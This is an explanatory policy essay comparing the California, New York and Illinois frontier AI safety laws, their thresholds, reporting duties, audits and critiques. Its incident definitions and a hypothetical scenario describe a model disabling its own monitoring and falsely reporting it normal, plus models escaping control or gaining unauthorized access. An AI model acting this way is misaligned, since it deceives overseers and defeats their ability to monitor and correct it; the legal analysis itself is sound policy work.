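# Can US State Laws on Frontier AI Safety Serve as Templates for Other Jurisdictions?

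## What do the laws of California, New York and Illinois require, and of whom?

Three US states have laws on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the general-purpose AI models that take the most computing power to build. California has the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. New York has the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, and Illinois has the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315. Each law requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing the risk of a catastrophe, publish a report with every new model, and report certain incidents to a state authority within a fixed time. The laws don't require a state official to approve a model before its release, or the model to pass any set test. A state can fine a large developer that breaks its own published plan or hides an incident.

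The governors who signed these laws recommended them to others. In his signing statement, Gavin Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Kathy Hochul said that New York's law built on California's and created a "unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. JB Pritzker of Illinois said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", the Daily Herald reported.

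A law can be a template in three senses. First, another legislature may copy its wording. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that gave the RAISE Act its final form, repeats much of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) word for word, and keeps wildfire forecasting in its list of AI's benefits to New Yorkers. Second, another legislature may impose the same kinds of duty on the same kinds of company, but write its own wording and numbers. Third, companies may follow the law's standard in places where it is not law. Illinois, for example, does not require a safety plan until 2028, but people there can read the plan that a developer has to post on its website for California. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine means the first two senses when it says in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three states use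 "the same core regulatory template".

All three laws are recent, and as of early December 2026 only California's is in force. In September 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding California bill, and then convened a working group that published its final report in June 2025. A California Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as an attempt to carry out that report's recommendations, much narrower than the vetoed bill and "very light-touch". Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it, and signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It also takes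 effect on 1 January 2027, except that the duties to publish a safety plan and to hire an auditor start on 1 January 2028.

### Which models count, and which companies

All three laws define a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, produces general-purpose output, and can be adapted to many different tasks. This includes the language model behind a chatbot but not a program that can only read X-rays. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.

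An operation here is one piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. To train a model, a developer's computers repeatedly adjust its weights (the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output), and each round of adjustment takes an enormous number of operations. The statutory figure counts all the operations used in training. It is easy to confuse with operations per second, which measures how fast a chip is. A hypothetical chip that sustains 10^15 operations per second would need 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years, to reach the statutory threshold. Ten thousand of these chips working together would need 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Using twenty thousand would cut the time to 58 days without changing the total number of operations or the model's legal status.

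The count also includes any fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), reinforcement learning (further training by rewarding good answers) or other material modification after the first training run, so a model that starts below the threshold can cross it later.

A frontier developer is whoever trains such a model or has begun to. The California and New York laws include a developer that "intends to use" enough computing power, so their duties can apply while training is still under way. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* omits those words from its definition, so a company partway through a training run might argue that the act does not cover it yet. In California and New York, the developer's own computing must meet the threshold, which seems to exclude a firm that makes small adjustments to another company's model.

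Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Under each statute, all revenue counts, whether or not it came from AI or from customers in the state. A small frontier developer owned by a large retail group would therefore count as large, while a start-up with billions in investment and few paying customers would not.

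Frontier developers below the revenue threshold have fewer duties. They must publish a basic report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. In California and Illinois, they also must not retaliate against certain employees who raise concerns. But in all three states, the civil penalties for missing reports and false statements apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that conceals an incident violates all three laws but faces no fine under those clauses, though a California employee who suffers retaliation can still sue.

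The three laws differ in geographic scope. New York's law applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts both Empire AI, a research consortium, and academic research at accredited New York universities. Illinois's law uses similar location wording in its registration duty but has no general clause on geographic scope. California's law has no geographic clause.

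### What counts as a catastrophe, and what counts as an incident

All three states define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

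The exclusions narrow the definition further. A risk does not count if it comes from information that people could find in much the same form without a foundation model, or from lawful activity of the federal government. It also does not count if the model worked alongside other software and did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price is not property damage. Because the harm has to come from one incident, the definition mostly excludes slow or scattered damage. For example, if a model acting on its own cheated a million people out of $2,000 each in separate scams, the $2 billion loss would fall outside the definition unless a court treated the scams as a single incident.

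A critical safety incident, the event that a developer has to report, is one of four things:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A frontier model deceives its own developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

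Only the last of these can happen before anyone has come to harm. The first counts only once somebody is hurt, so a company would have nothing to report under these laws if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of its best model and no injury had followed. SB 53's whistleblower protections use a wider definition, under which damage to property is enough and the model can be any foundation model. None of the three states uses that wording in its reporting duty.

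### The three laws side by side

The table follows the enacted texts.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Scope | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds; only models with a link to New York; university research exempt | Same thresholds; registration for models with a link to Illinois |
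| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Same | Same |
| Framework | Ten topics; yearly review; changes public within 30 days | Same ten topics, "in detail" | Same as California |
| Transparency report | With each new or substantially modified model | Same | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent |
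| Whistleblower protection | Ban on retaliation, anonymous internal channel, court remedies | No section | Ban on retaliation, anonymous internal channel |
| Third-party audit | None | None | Every year |
| Registration | None | Renewal every two years | Renewal every year |
| Receiving agency | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; for incidents, also the Attorney General |
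| Rulemaking power | Only to recognize equivalent federal rules on incident reporting | General power, including new reporting duties | No general clause |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for failing to register | Same as New York |

Some published summaries disagree with this table. Some give Illinois's incident deadline as 15 days, which is California's figure; the enrolled Illinois text gives 72 hours. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, still describes New York's law as having a test of $100 million in computing costs and a threshold of 100 people for catastrophic risk. The amended New York text contains neither. *New York's RAISE Act* (National Law Review, 2026) explains where the computing-cost test came from. The text that Hochul signed in December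 2025 used computing costs to decide who was covered, but lawmakers had already agreed to replace that test with the $500 million one.

New York did not keep a duty to hire an auditor, though summaries also differ on this point. The ten sections of the amended act run from definitions to rulemaking, and none requires an audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gets this right but is inconsistent about California. Its text lists filing a disclosure statement among California's existing requirements, while its comparison chart correctly shows that California has no such requirement. The same alert dates Pritzker's signature to 7 July, but Skadden, the law firm Morrison Foerster and the Daily Herald place it on Monday, 6 July.

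### What a developer has to publish

The central document is the frontier AI framework, in which a large frontier developer describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. In a typical framework, the company would name a capability that worries it, such as being able to guide a non-expert through making a pathogen. It would set a threshold for that capability and explain how it will test whether a model has reached it. It would then say which safeguards apply above the threshold, and who inside the company reviews the test results and safeguards before the model goes on sale.

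The statutes list ten topics, and that chain covers about three of them. The others are the use of national, international and industry standards; the use of outside parties to assess risks and safeguards; the rules for updating the framework; cybersecurity for the weights of unreleased models; the response to critical safety incidents; internal governance to ensure that staff follow the framework; and the risks of internal use. The statutes include internal use because a company can use a model extensively on its own projects without selling it to anyone, and they specifically mention the danger that such a model gets around the company's oversight.

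None of the three legislatures told companies what to write under these headings. A California or Illinois framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic. New York requires slightly more, a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" it. A company could set a high threshold and weak safeguards and still have a valid framework, provided that it was candid about both. The developer must then comply with what it wrote, and can be fined if it doesn't. It may change its framework whenever it likes, but if the change is material, it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

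The second document is the transparency report, which developers must publish before or when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. All frontier developers must include a website, a way to get in touch, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. A company that already puts this information in a system card or model card, the technical document that usually accompanies a release, does not need to publish it again. Illinois requires the large developers' summaries to be machine-readable.

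Illinois requires companies to publish transparency reports from 1 January 2027, when its act takes effect. These reports must include summaries of assessments that the company made under its framework, but Illinois does not require a framework until a year later. This gap should not matter much in practice, because Illinois and California use the same revenue and computing thresholds, and a company that Illinois covers will normally have a framework for California already.

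Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. No frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large frontier developers also may not make such statements about how they follow their frameworks. Neither ban applies to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

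### What a developer has to tell the state, and who else may tell it

Some information goes to the government but not to the public. Besides reporting incidents, a large developer sends the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, by default every three months. In California, the company may choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the Office of Emergency Services in writing; in New York and Illinois, the agency has to agree to the change. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from public-records law in all three states. The public instead gets an annual report with anonymous, aggregated information on incidents, which California's emergency office has to produce from 1 January 2027, New York's new office from 1 January 2028 and the Illinois agency by 1 January 2029.

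California and Illinois also protect "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not forbid or punish their reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person who reports through it monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. The Illinois provisions follow California's almost clause by clause, while New York's law has no such section. Davis Wright Tremaine lists internal reporting among the distinctive features of the Illinois law, but it distinguishes that law only from New York's.

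California gives whistleblowers more help in court than Illinois does. Once an employee in California shows that a protected disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee even without the disclosure. A judge can also issue an early injunction and award attorney's fees. The Illinois act, SB 315, does not contain these terms, but the Illinois General Assembly added a line to the state's general Whistleblower Act that protects any employee, covered or not, from retaliation for disclosing a violation of SB 315 in good faith.

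New York and Illinois require registration. From 1 January 2027 a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, even partly, in either state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement gives the company's names and addresses, its owners (everyone with at least 5 percent if it is private, or at least 50 percent if it is publicly traded) and three contact people. Each state publishes a list of the companies that file and divides the cost of running the law among them. New York's registration is already open. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a new office in the Department of Financial Services, DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), handles it, and that the state's Attorney General, Letitia James, announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

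New York's office, unlike its counterparts, can also write rules. It may adopt regulations to implement the act and may consider further reporting or publication requirements, for instance on what a company must disclose after an incident. California's Office of Emergency Services has no general rulemaking power under SB 53. The state's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions each year and sends recommendations to the legislature, which would have to amend the law. Outside SB 53, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies on 18 September 2026 to develop safety regulations for AI, as Kuang reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The governor's press release of 18 November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), announces next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

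All three laws also contain a deemed-compliance clause, which treats meeting a designated federal rule as meeting the state one. In California and New York the clause covers only incident reporting, and a company that uses it in New York must still send copies of its federal reports to the state office. The Illinois clause can cover the whole act, but a federal rule qualifies only if, among other things, it requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies this audit condition as the difference from the other two states.

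### The Illinois audit

A large developer must hire an independent third party to audit it every year, from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements. The auditor does not have to test a model or decide whether it is safe, so a company that faithfully follows a weak framework should pass. Morrison Foerster calls these audits "safety audits of frontier AI models", which could mislead.

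The audit provision is fairly detailed. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions, but may require the auditor to read the material on the premises and take no copies. The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviation and recommend improvements. It must also assess internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for compliance have real authority, and a lead auditor must sign it.

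Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must post a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the Attorney General. If either of them asks for access to the report, the act still lets the developer redact it, so the auditor may be the only outsider to see the unredacted version.

California and New York have nothing comparable. The frameworks they require must cover the use of third parties to assess risk, which Latham & Watkins describe as "a self-described policy commitment rather than an affirmative audit mandate". A company could presumably comply by stating that it uses no third parties.

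### One incident in three states

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue sells access to a frontier model in California, New York and Illinois, and has registered where required. At 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027, its engineers find in the logs that the model, while working on the company's own code, switched off part of the system that monitors it and then reported that the system was running normally. Nobody had set up a test to provoke this. The engineers see at once that a model able to do this unnoticed makes a catastrophe materially more likely. No one has been harmed, but the event fits the fourth kind of critical safety incident in all three statutes.

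New York and Illinois both set a 72-hour deadline. In Illinois, the period starts when the company learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. In New York, it starts either then or when there is a determination that an incident has occurred, and a careful company would use whichever comes first. The company must therefore notify the New York office in the Department of Financial Services, the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Illinois Attorney General by nine o'clock on Thursday, 4 March. It has until Tuesday, 16 March, 15 days after the discovery, to notify California's Office of Emergency Services.

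One report could probably go to all four recipients. Each state asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a short and plain statement of what happened. The states' reporting forms also ask whether internal use was involved. The company can amend its report if it learns more. After writing the report for New York by Thursday, the company would gain little by waiting another twelve days to send it to California.

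If the model's access also included the controls of a chemical plant, creating an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company would have 24 hours from discovering that risk, under all three laws, to tell an appropriate authority. This need not be the agency that receives ordinary reports. The statutes mention law enforcement and public safety agencies with jurisdiction, so the company would first call whichever one can act at the plant. The safe course is to file the ordinary reports as well.

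If the company keeps quiet, California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. New York and Illinois can each seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million if the company has violated that state's act before. With one violation in each state, the combined maximum is $3 million for a company with no earlier violations and $7 million for one with earlier violations in both New York and Illinois. That is between 0.15 and 0.35 percent of this developer's annual revenue. Even for a company with revenue just above the $500 million threshold, $7 million would be 1.4 percent. The actual penalties could be lower, because each law ties the amount to the severity of the violation.

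The total penalty could also be higher. No statute specifies how to count violations, so an Illinois prosecutor might treat failing to notify the agency and failing to notify the Attorney General as two. If the company promised in its framework to report incidents promptly, failing to report also violates the framework. If the company states in its next transparency report that the model has shown no sign of evading oversight, that statement is materially false and a separate violation in each state. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for these penalties; people harmed by the failure to report cannot sue under the acts.

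If the company had made the same discovery on 1 December 2026, it would have had to report it only to California. If its revenue had been $400 million, it would still have had to file the same reports in March 2027 by the same deadlines, but it would not have faced a fine for failing to do so. The states might then have learned of the discovery only if one of the engineers who read the logs reported it. California and Illinois law would protect that engineer for going to the Attorney General if handling such risks was part of the job. New York's RAISE Act offers no protection of its own.

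## Why are these laws justified by transparency and accountability, and does the reasoning hold?

The three laws require a company to describe how it manages catastrophic risk, but they don't set a limit on how much risk is acceptable. Legislators settled on this approach after a stricter one failed. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have required developers to adopt reasonable safeguards, keep the ability to shut a model down, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, observed that state bills on frontier AI then put more weight on transparency and less on liability.

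### The argument, step by step

Supporters start from the fact that a developer knows far more about its model than a government does, because it trains the model, runs the tests and reads the logs, and that it keeps much of this information to itself. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on how much they disclose. The average score was 47 percent for information about risks and 31 percent for information about what the company does to reduce those risks.

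These laws leave the safety plan to the company and require the company to publish it, because detailed safety rules written by a legislature might be wrong and would soon be out of date. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues reported that models were generally unable to carry out a multi-day programming project on their own. Seventeen months later, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, described models that had found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. A statute written in June 2025 that listed the tests a model must pass would probably have listed the wrong ones, whereas a company can revise its tests without waiting for a new bill.

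The plan has legal force because the company must publish it and comply with it. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised to test their models and adopt safety protocols, in commitments linked to a 2024 summit in Seoul, but those commitments were voluntary, and no state could fine a company for breaking them. Federal policy has stayed closer to this voluntary approach. In October 2026 the White House and leading AI companies released a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes as a path toward self-regulation.

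The last step is that governments can use incident reports to learn what goes wrong in practice and later write more specific rules. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the hope that disclosure will create "the information infrastructure that future AI policy will need".

Ziosi and colleagues present all this as an answer to the "evidence dilemma", a term from the International AI Safety Report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A government may entrench a useless policy if it acts on thin evidence, or act too late if it waits for more. A disclosure law commits the government to little, so it can act early without much risk of being badly wrong.

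### "Trust but verify"

The California Report came from the working group that Newsom convened after his veto. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group. The report endorsed no particular bill but recommended the principle of "trust but verify". Under this principle, a government relies on developers' expertise and lets them make the first assessment of their own models, but makes sure that somebody else can check their claims.

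Bommasani and colleagues proposed checking developers' disclosures through outside evaluators, whistleblowers and incident reports. They said disclosure would not be enough on its own, and called transparency "an instrumental, rather than terminal, goal". One of their reasons was that even developers don't fully understand their own models, so an honest disclosure can still miss the main danger.

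Bommasani and colleagues base much of their case on the history of tobacco. By the 1950s, researchers had good evidence that smoking caused lung cancer. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed it, but the companies campaigned to make the question look open. The first regulation, in 1966, required one line on each packet warning that smoking may be hazardous. The companies had lobbied against anything stronger, including a South Dakota proposal for a skull and crossbones. Lawsuits eventually made the internal evidence public, and a 1998 settlement required the companies to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. Bommasani and colleagues infer that governments need to see a company's internal risk research and need an independent check on how the company presents it.

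They draw a similar lesson from the oil industry. A 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures, and ExxonMobil's researchers later modeled global warming quite accurately while the company publicly called such projections speculative. They argue that outside assessment could have given policymakers the evidence sooner. They also draw a lesson about timing from the early internet. In 1988, a graduate student's program spread to between 5 and 10 percent of all connected machines within a day. Researchers had warned about weak security for years, but by then the weaknesses were part of the design.

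These cases support the state laws less directly than they may seem to. The 1966 warning label was a mandated disclosure, and it achieved little. The companies' private research, which courts forced them to hand over, mattered more. A frontier AI framework is more like the label than the research, because the company writes it for publication. The claim about oil is plausible, but nobody can test it.

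The report's success stories are pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts, and each depends on binding standards. Regulators evaluate the toxicity of pesticides, codes cap the height of a stair at 7.5 inches, and the US has required seat belts in every new car since 1968. These examples show that an industry can do well under firm rules, which supports the case for SB 1047 at least as much as the case for SB 53. They also weaken the argument that detailed rules become outdated too quickly, because building codes are very detailed and officials keep updating them. Rapid change is a good reason not to write technical standards into a statute, but a legislature could let an agency write and revise them.

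Bommasani and colleagues did not claim that AI companies share the motives of tobacco companies, and noted the objection that AI companies volunteer much more information. Carnegie's 2026 report should not count as independent support for their conclusions, because Scott Singer was a lead writer of both documents.

### The reasons the lawmakers gave

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, emphasized fairness between companies. His office wrote in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that SB 53 would "establish a level playing field" by turning existing voluntary commitments into law. The idea is that a company that pays for careful testing should not be at a disadvantage to one that skips it. In *Governing Frontier AI*, Tran (2025) contrasts Anthropic, which already published detailed risk assessments, with xAI, which drew criticism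 for opaque testing after its chatbot Grok produced antisemitic content.

Newsom's reasons developed over time. In his veto message, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), he agreed that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" but wanted regulation based on evidence about where the technology was heading. A year later, in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) stressed that the new law would help the state monitor incidents and respond quickly. This emergency-response justification would hold even if the public never read the frameworks. In his press release, he added public trust in the technology as a third benefit.

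Stateline's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025) describes both states' bills as attempts to prevent frontier models from causing dozens of casualties or billion-dollar damage. By the time Governor Hochul signed New York's bill, consistency with California had become a separate reason for it.

In Illinois, Governor Pritzker spoke mainly about accountability. He said that without guardrails, a handful of actors could "evade accountability and push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, argued that the harms were already real and cited a mass shooting inspired by AI and an AI-assisted attack on a municipal water utility. Neither example fits the act well, because its thresholds for casualties and damage are high. A chatbot that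 only encouraged a gunman would fall outside the act's definition no matter how many people he shot, because it would not have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, acted on its own or escaped anyone's control.

### Who can see, and who can impose a consequence

Lawmakers tend to use "transparency" and "accountability" together, but a company is transparent if outsiders can see what it does, and accountable if somebody can impose consequences on it for what it does. Smaller frontier developers, which face no fines under these laws, are required to be transparent but have little accountability. The table sorts the main provisions.

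| Provision | Who can see | Who can impose a consequence, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Anyone, apart from redactions | The Attorney General, if the developer doesn't follow it |
| Transparency report | Anyone, apart from redactions | The Attorney General, if a large developer omits it or makes false statements in it |
| Incident report | State agencies; the public gets anonymous annual information | The Attorney General, for failing to report |
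| Summary of internal-use risks | State agencies only | The Attorney General, for failing to send it |
| Whistleblower protection (California and Illinois) | Whoever receives the employee's report | The Attorney General, if the report reveals a violation |
| Third-party audit (Illinois) | The auditor; the public gets a summary and a redacted copy | The Attorney General, if the audit reveals a violation |

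Almost every consequence under these acts depends on one official in each state deciding to sue. The penalty connected to an incident is for failing to report it, so a company that suffers a disaster and reports it on time owes nothing unless it also broke its framework or made a false statement.

Whistleblower protection serves both transparency and accountability, and the duty to follow a framework strengthens it. Bommasani and colleagues point out that many whistleblower laws protect only people who report illegal acts. An employee who revealed that a company had released a model in breach of its own safety policy might therefore have had no protection. The California and Illinois laws make such a breach illegal. But California's SB 53 as enacted protects fewer people than its July 2025 draft, which also covered contractors and employees with no role in managing risk. *California AI Law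 Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes the late amendments for this.

### A precise promise and a vague one

A company's duty to follow its framework is only as strong as the framework's wording. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, are each about to release a frontier model. Alder's framework says that before any release, two outside groups will each have at least ten working days to test the model with its safeguards switched off. Birch's framework says that the company will arrange appropriate external testing before release. Both companies give two groups access on the morning of Monday, 1 March, and release their models on the morning of Wednesday, 10 March.

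The testers have had seven working days. Alder has broken its promise, and to prove it an Attorney General needs only the release date, which is public, and the date in the testers' contracts. To win a case against Birch, the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that seven days was not "appropriate". Birch could bring experts to testify that it was, and point out that no law sets a minimum.

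Alder and Birch behaved identically, but only Alder is likely to be fined, which gives every company a reason to write like Birch. New York's requirement to describe each topic "in detail" discourages this, but none of the three states requires numbers or dates. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, raised a similar problem in comments on a federal proposal: "Pinning these terms down is what determines whether anything is enforceable."

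Real commitments often fall in between. Bommasani and colleagues quote a 2025 Google threshold for models that could help with major cyberattacks and cut their cost by a factor of ten or more. The threshold is numerical, but anyone trying to prove that a model had crossed it would first have to establish what such an attack costs without the model. An Anthropic threshold from the same year covered models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction, and companies and prosecutors could argue for a long time about what "significantly" means.

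A precise promise can also be a poor one. Alder would comply if it hired two incompetent groups for ten days each.

### Companies set their own standard

Critics most often object that companies set their own standards and can make them easy to meet. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that SB 53 requires a developer to describe a risk but not to mitigate it. Some of the laws' supporters agree, including Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the Illinois act. He told Dougherty that a company could do everything in its framework and still release something risky.

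A company can also lower its standard later. It has 30 days to publish a material change, so Alder could apparently cut its ten days to three on 1 March, release its model on 10 March, and publish the new framework at the end of the month.

Defenders reply that the change would at least become public. Bommasani and colleagues expect a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety because outsiders would notice any backsliding. John Bailey makes a more modest case in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow, and notes that it holds developers to safety commitments.

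The predicted race to the top was supposed to come from disclosure combined with third-party verification, but California and New York do not require such verification. In July 2025, an Assembly committee amended SB 53 to require annual audits from 2030, which would have given a young auditing industry time to grow, but the final law requires none. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that tech industry lobbying weakened the law. California therefore adopted nearly all of the "trust" half of its working group's principle but only part of the "verify" half.

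California has since begun to fill the gap. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two newer laws, one that creates government-credentialed auditors and another that requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. In a September 2026 order, Governor Newsom asked agencies for recommendations on making independent verification mandatory.

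Illinois does require audits, and there the objection came from industry. Ninia Linero of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told legislators that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. That seems wrong for an audit that checks compliance rather than safety, but she has a point about companies like Birch, because deciding whether testing was "appropriate" is subjective. Gadinis (2026) argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standard-setting as well as auditing. Common standards would give auditors clearer criteria to check.

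### Who reads the disclosures?

Research on mandated disclosure in other fields gives some grounds for pessimism. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued that such mandates, including those for loan terms and medical consent forms, usually fail because people don't read the documents, don't understand them or don't act on them. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil were more hopeful in *Full Disclosure* (2007), finding that disclosure can work if people get the information when they are making a choice, in a form they can use, and if the discloser then responds to what they choose. A good example is the hygiene grade posted by Los Angeles restaurants, a single letter that diners can read in a second before deciding whether to eat somewhere else.

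Frontier AI frameworks do badly on these criteria. They are technical, companies may redact them, and nobody turns them into a grade. Even a reader who fully understood one could do little with it, because refusing to use a chatbot doesn't protect them from a pathogen that the chatbot helps someone else make. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that individuals can't meaningfully "opt out" of such effects.

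The better defense is that the disclosures are mainly for specialists rather than ordinary consumers. Engineers at rival companies, academic researchers and some journalists can tell whether a test is serious and explain it to legislators, insurers and corporate customers, who have decisions to make. This seems largely right, and it greatly weakens Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objection, which concerns people facing unfamiliar decisions alone. But the laws then depend on these specialists and, except for the Illinois audit, neither pay them nor give them access to the unredacted text. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a concrete plan for using what companies disclose, to avoid "transparency washing", or disclosure that changes nothing. How specialists have used the first frameworks has to be judged from California's first-year record. A state that required franker judgments from companies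 would also come closer to the constitutional limits on compelled speech.

### Will incident reports supply the evidence?

Other reporting systems have had trouble producing useful evidence. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and four years later the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Bommasani and colleagues put the cost of administering that system at billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the benefits are probably larger. They also warn that people often fail to report even when a law requires it, as with adverse reactions to vaccines.

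They advised states to begin with a narrow definition, so that trivial reports would not bury the serious ones, and to widen it as they learned. The three states did begin narrowly, but perhaps too narrowly, because near misses are much of what makes incident reporting useful. Aviation's confidential system for reporting safety incidents, for example, lets pilots report problems that hurt nobody. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 required developers to report any unauthorized access to a model's weights, whether or not anyone was hurt, but the legislature dropped this requirement. Years could pass with few or no reports, and that would not show that nothing had gone wrong. Mackenzie Arnold of the LawAI research institute wants mandatory reporting to come with the ability to investigate serious incidents.

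### Is this a job for the states?

*AI Policy Contagion*, from R Street, another free-market think tank, objects to state frontier AI safety laws altogether. It argues that catastrophic risks such as chemical and biological weapons are best left to federal policymakers, who have more information and the security clearances to weigh the trade-offs.

State officials can do most of what these laws require without a security clearance. They don't need secret information to receive a report or to compare what a company did with what it promised. R Street's argument is stronger about using the reports. An agency might well need classified information to judge whether a model's advice on pathogens goes beyond what a hostile laboratory already knows, and a state emergency office is unlikely to have that information. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that states could rely on federal AI institutions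 for standardized risk evaluations, which would help if those institutions were willing. The need for federal help is also a reason to want a federal law, but it is not obviously a reason for states to wait for one. In the tobacco case, weaker federal rules displaced stronger state ones.

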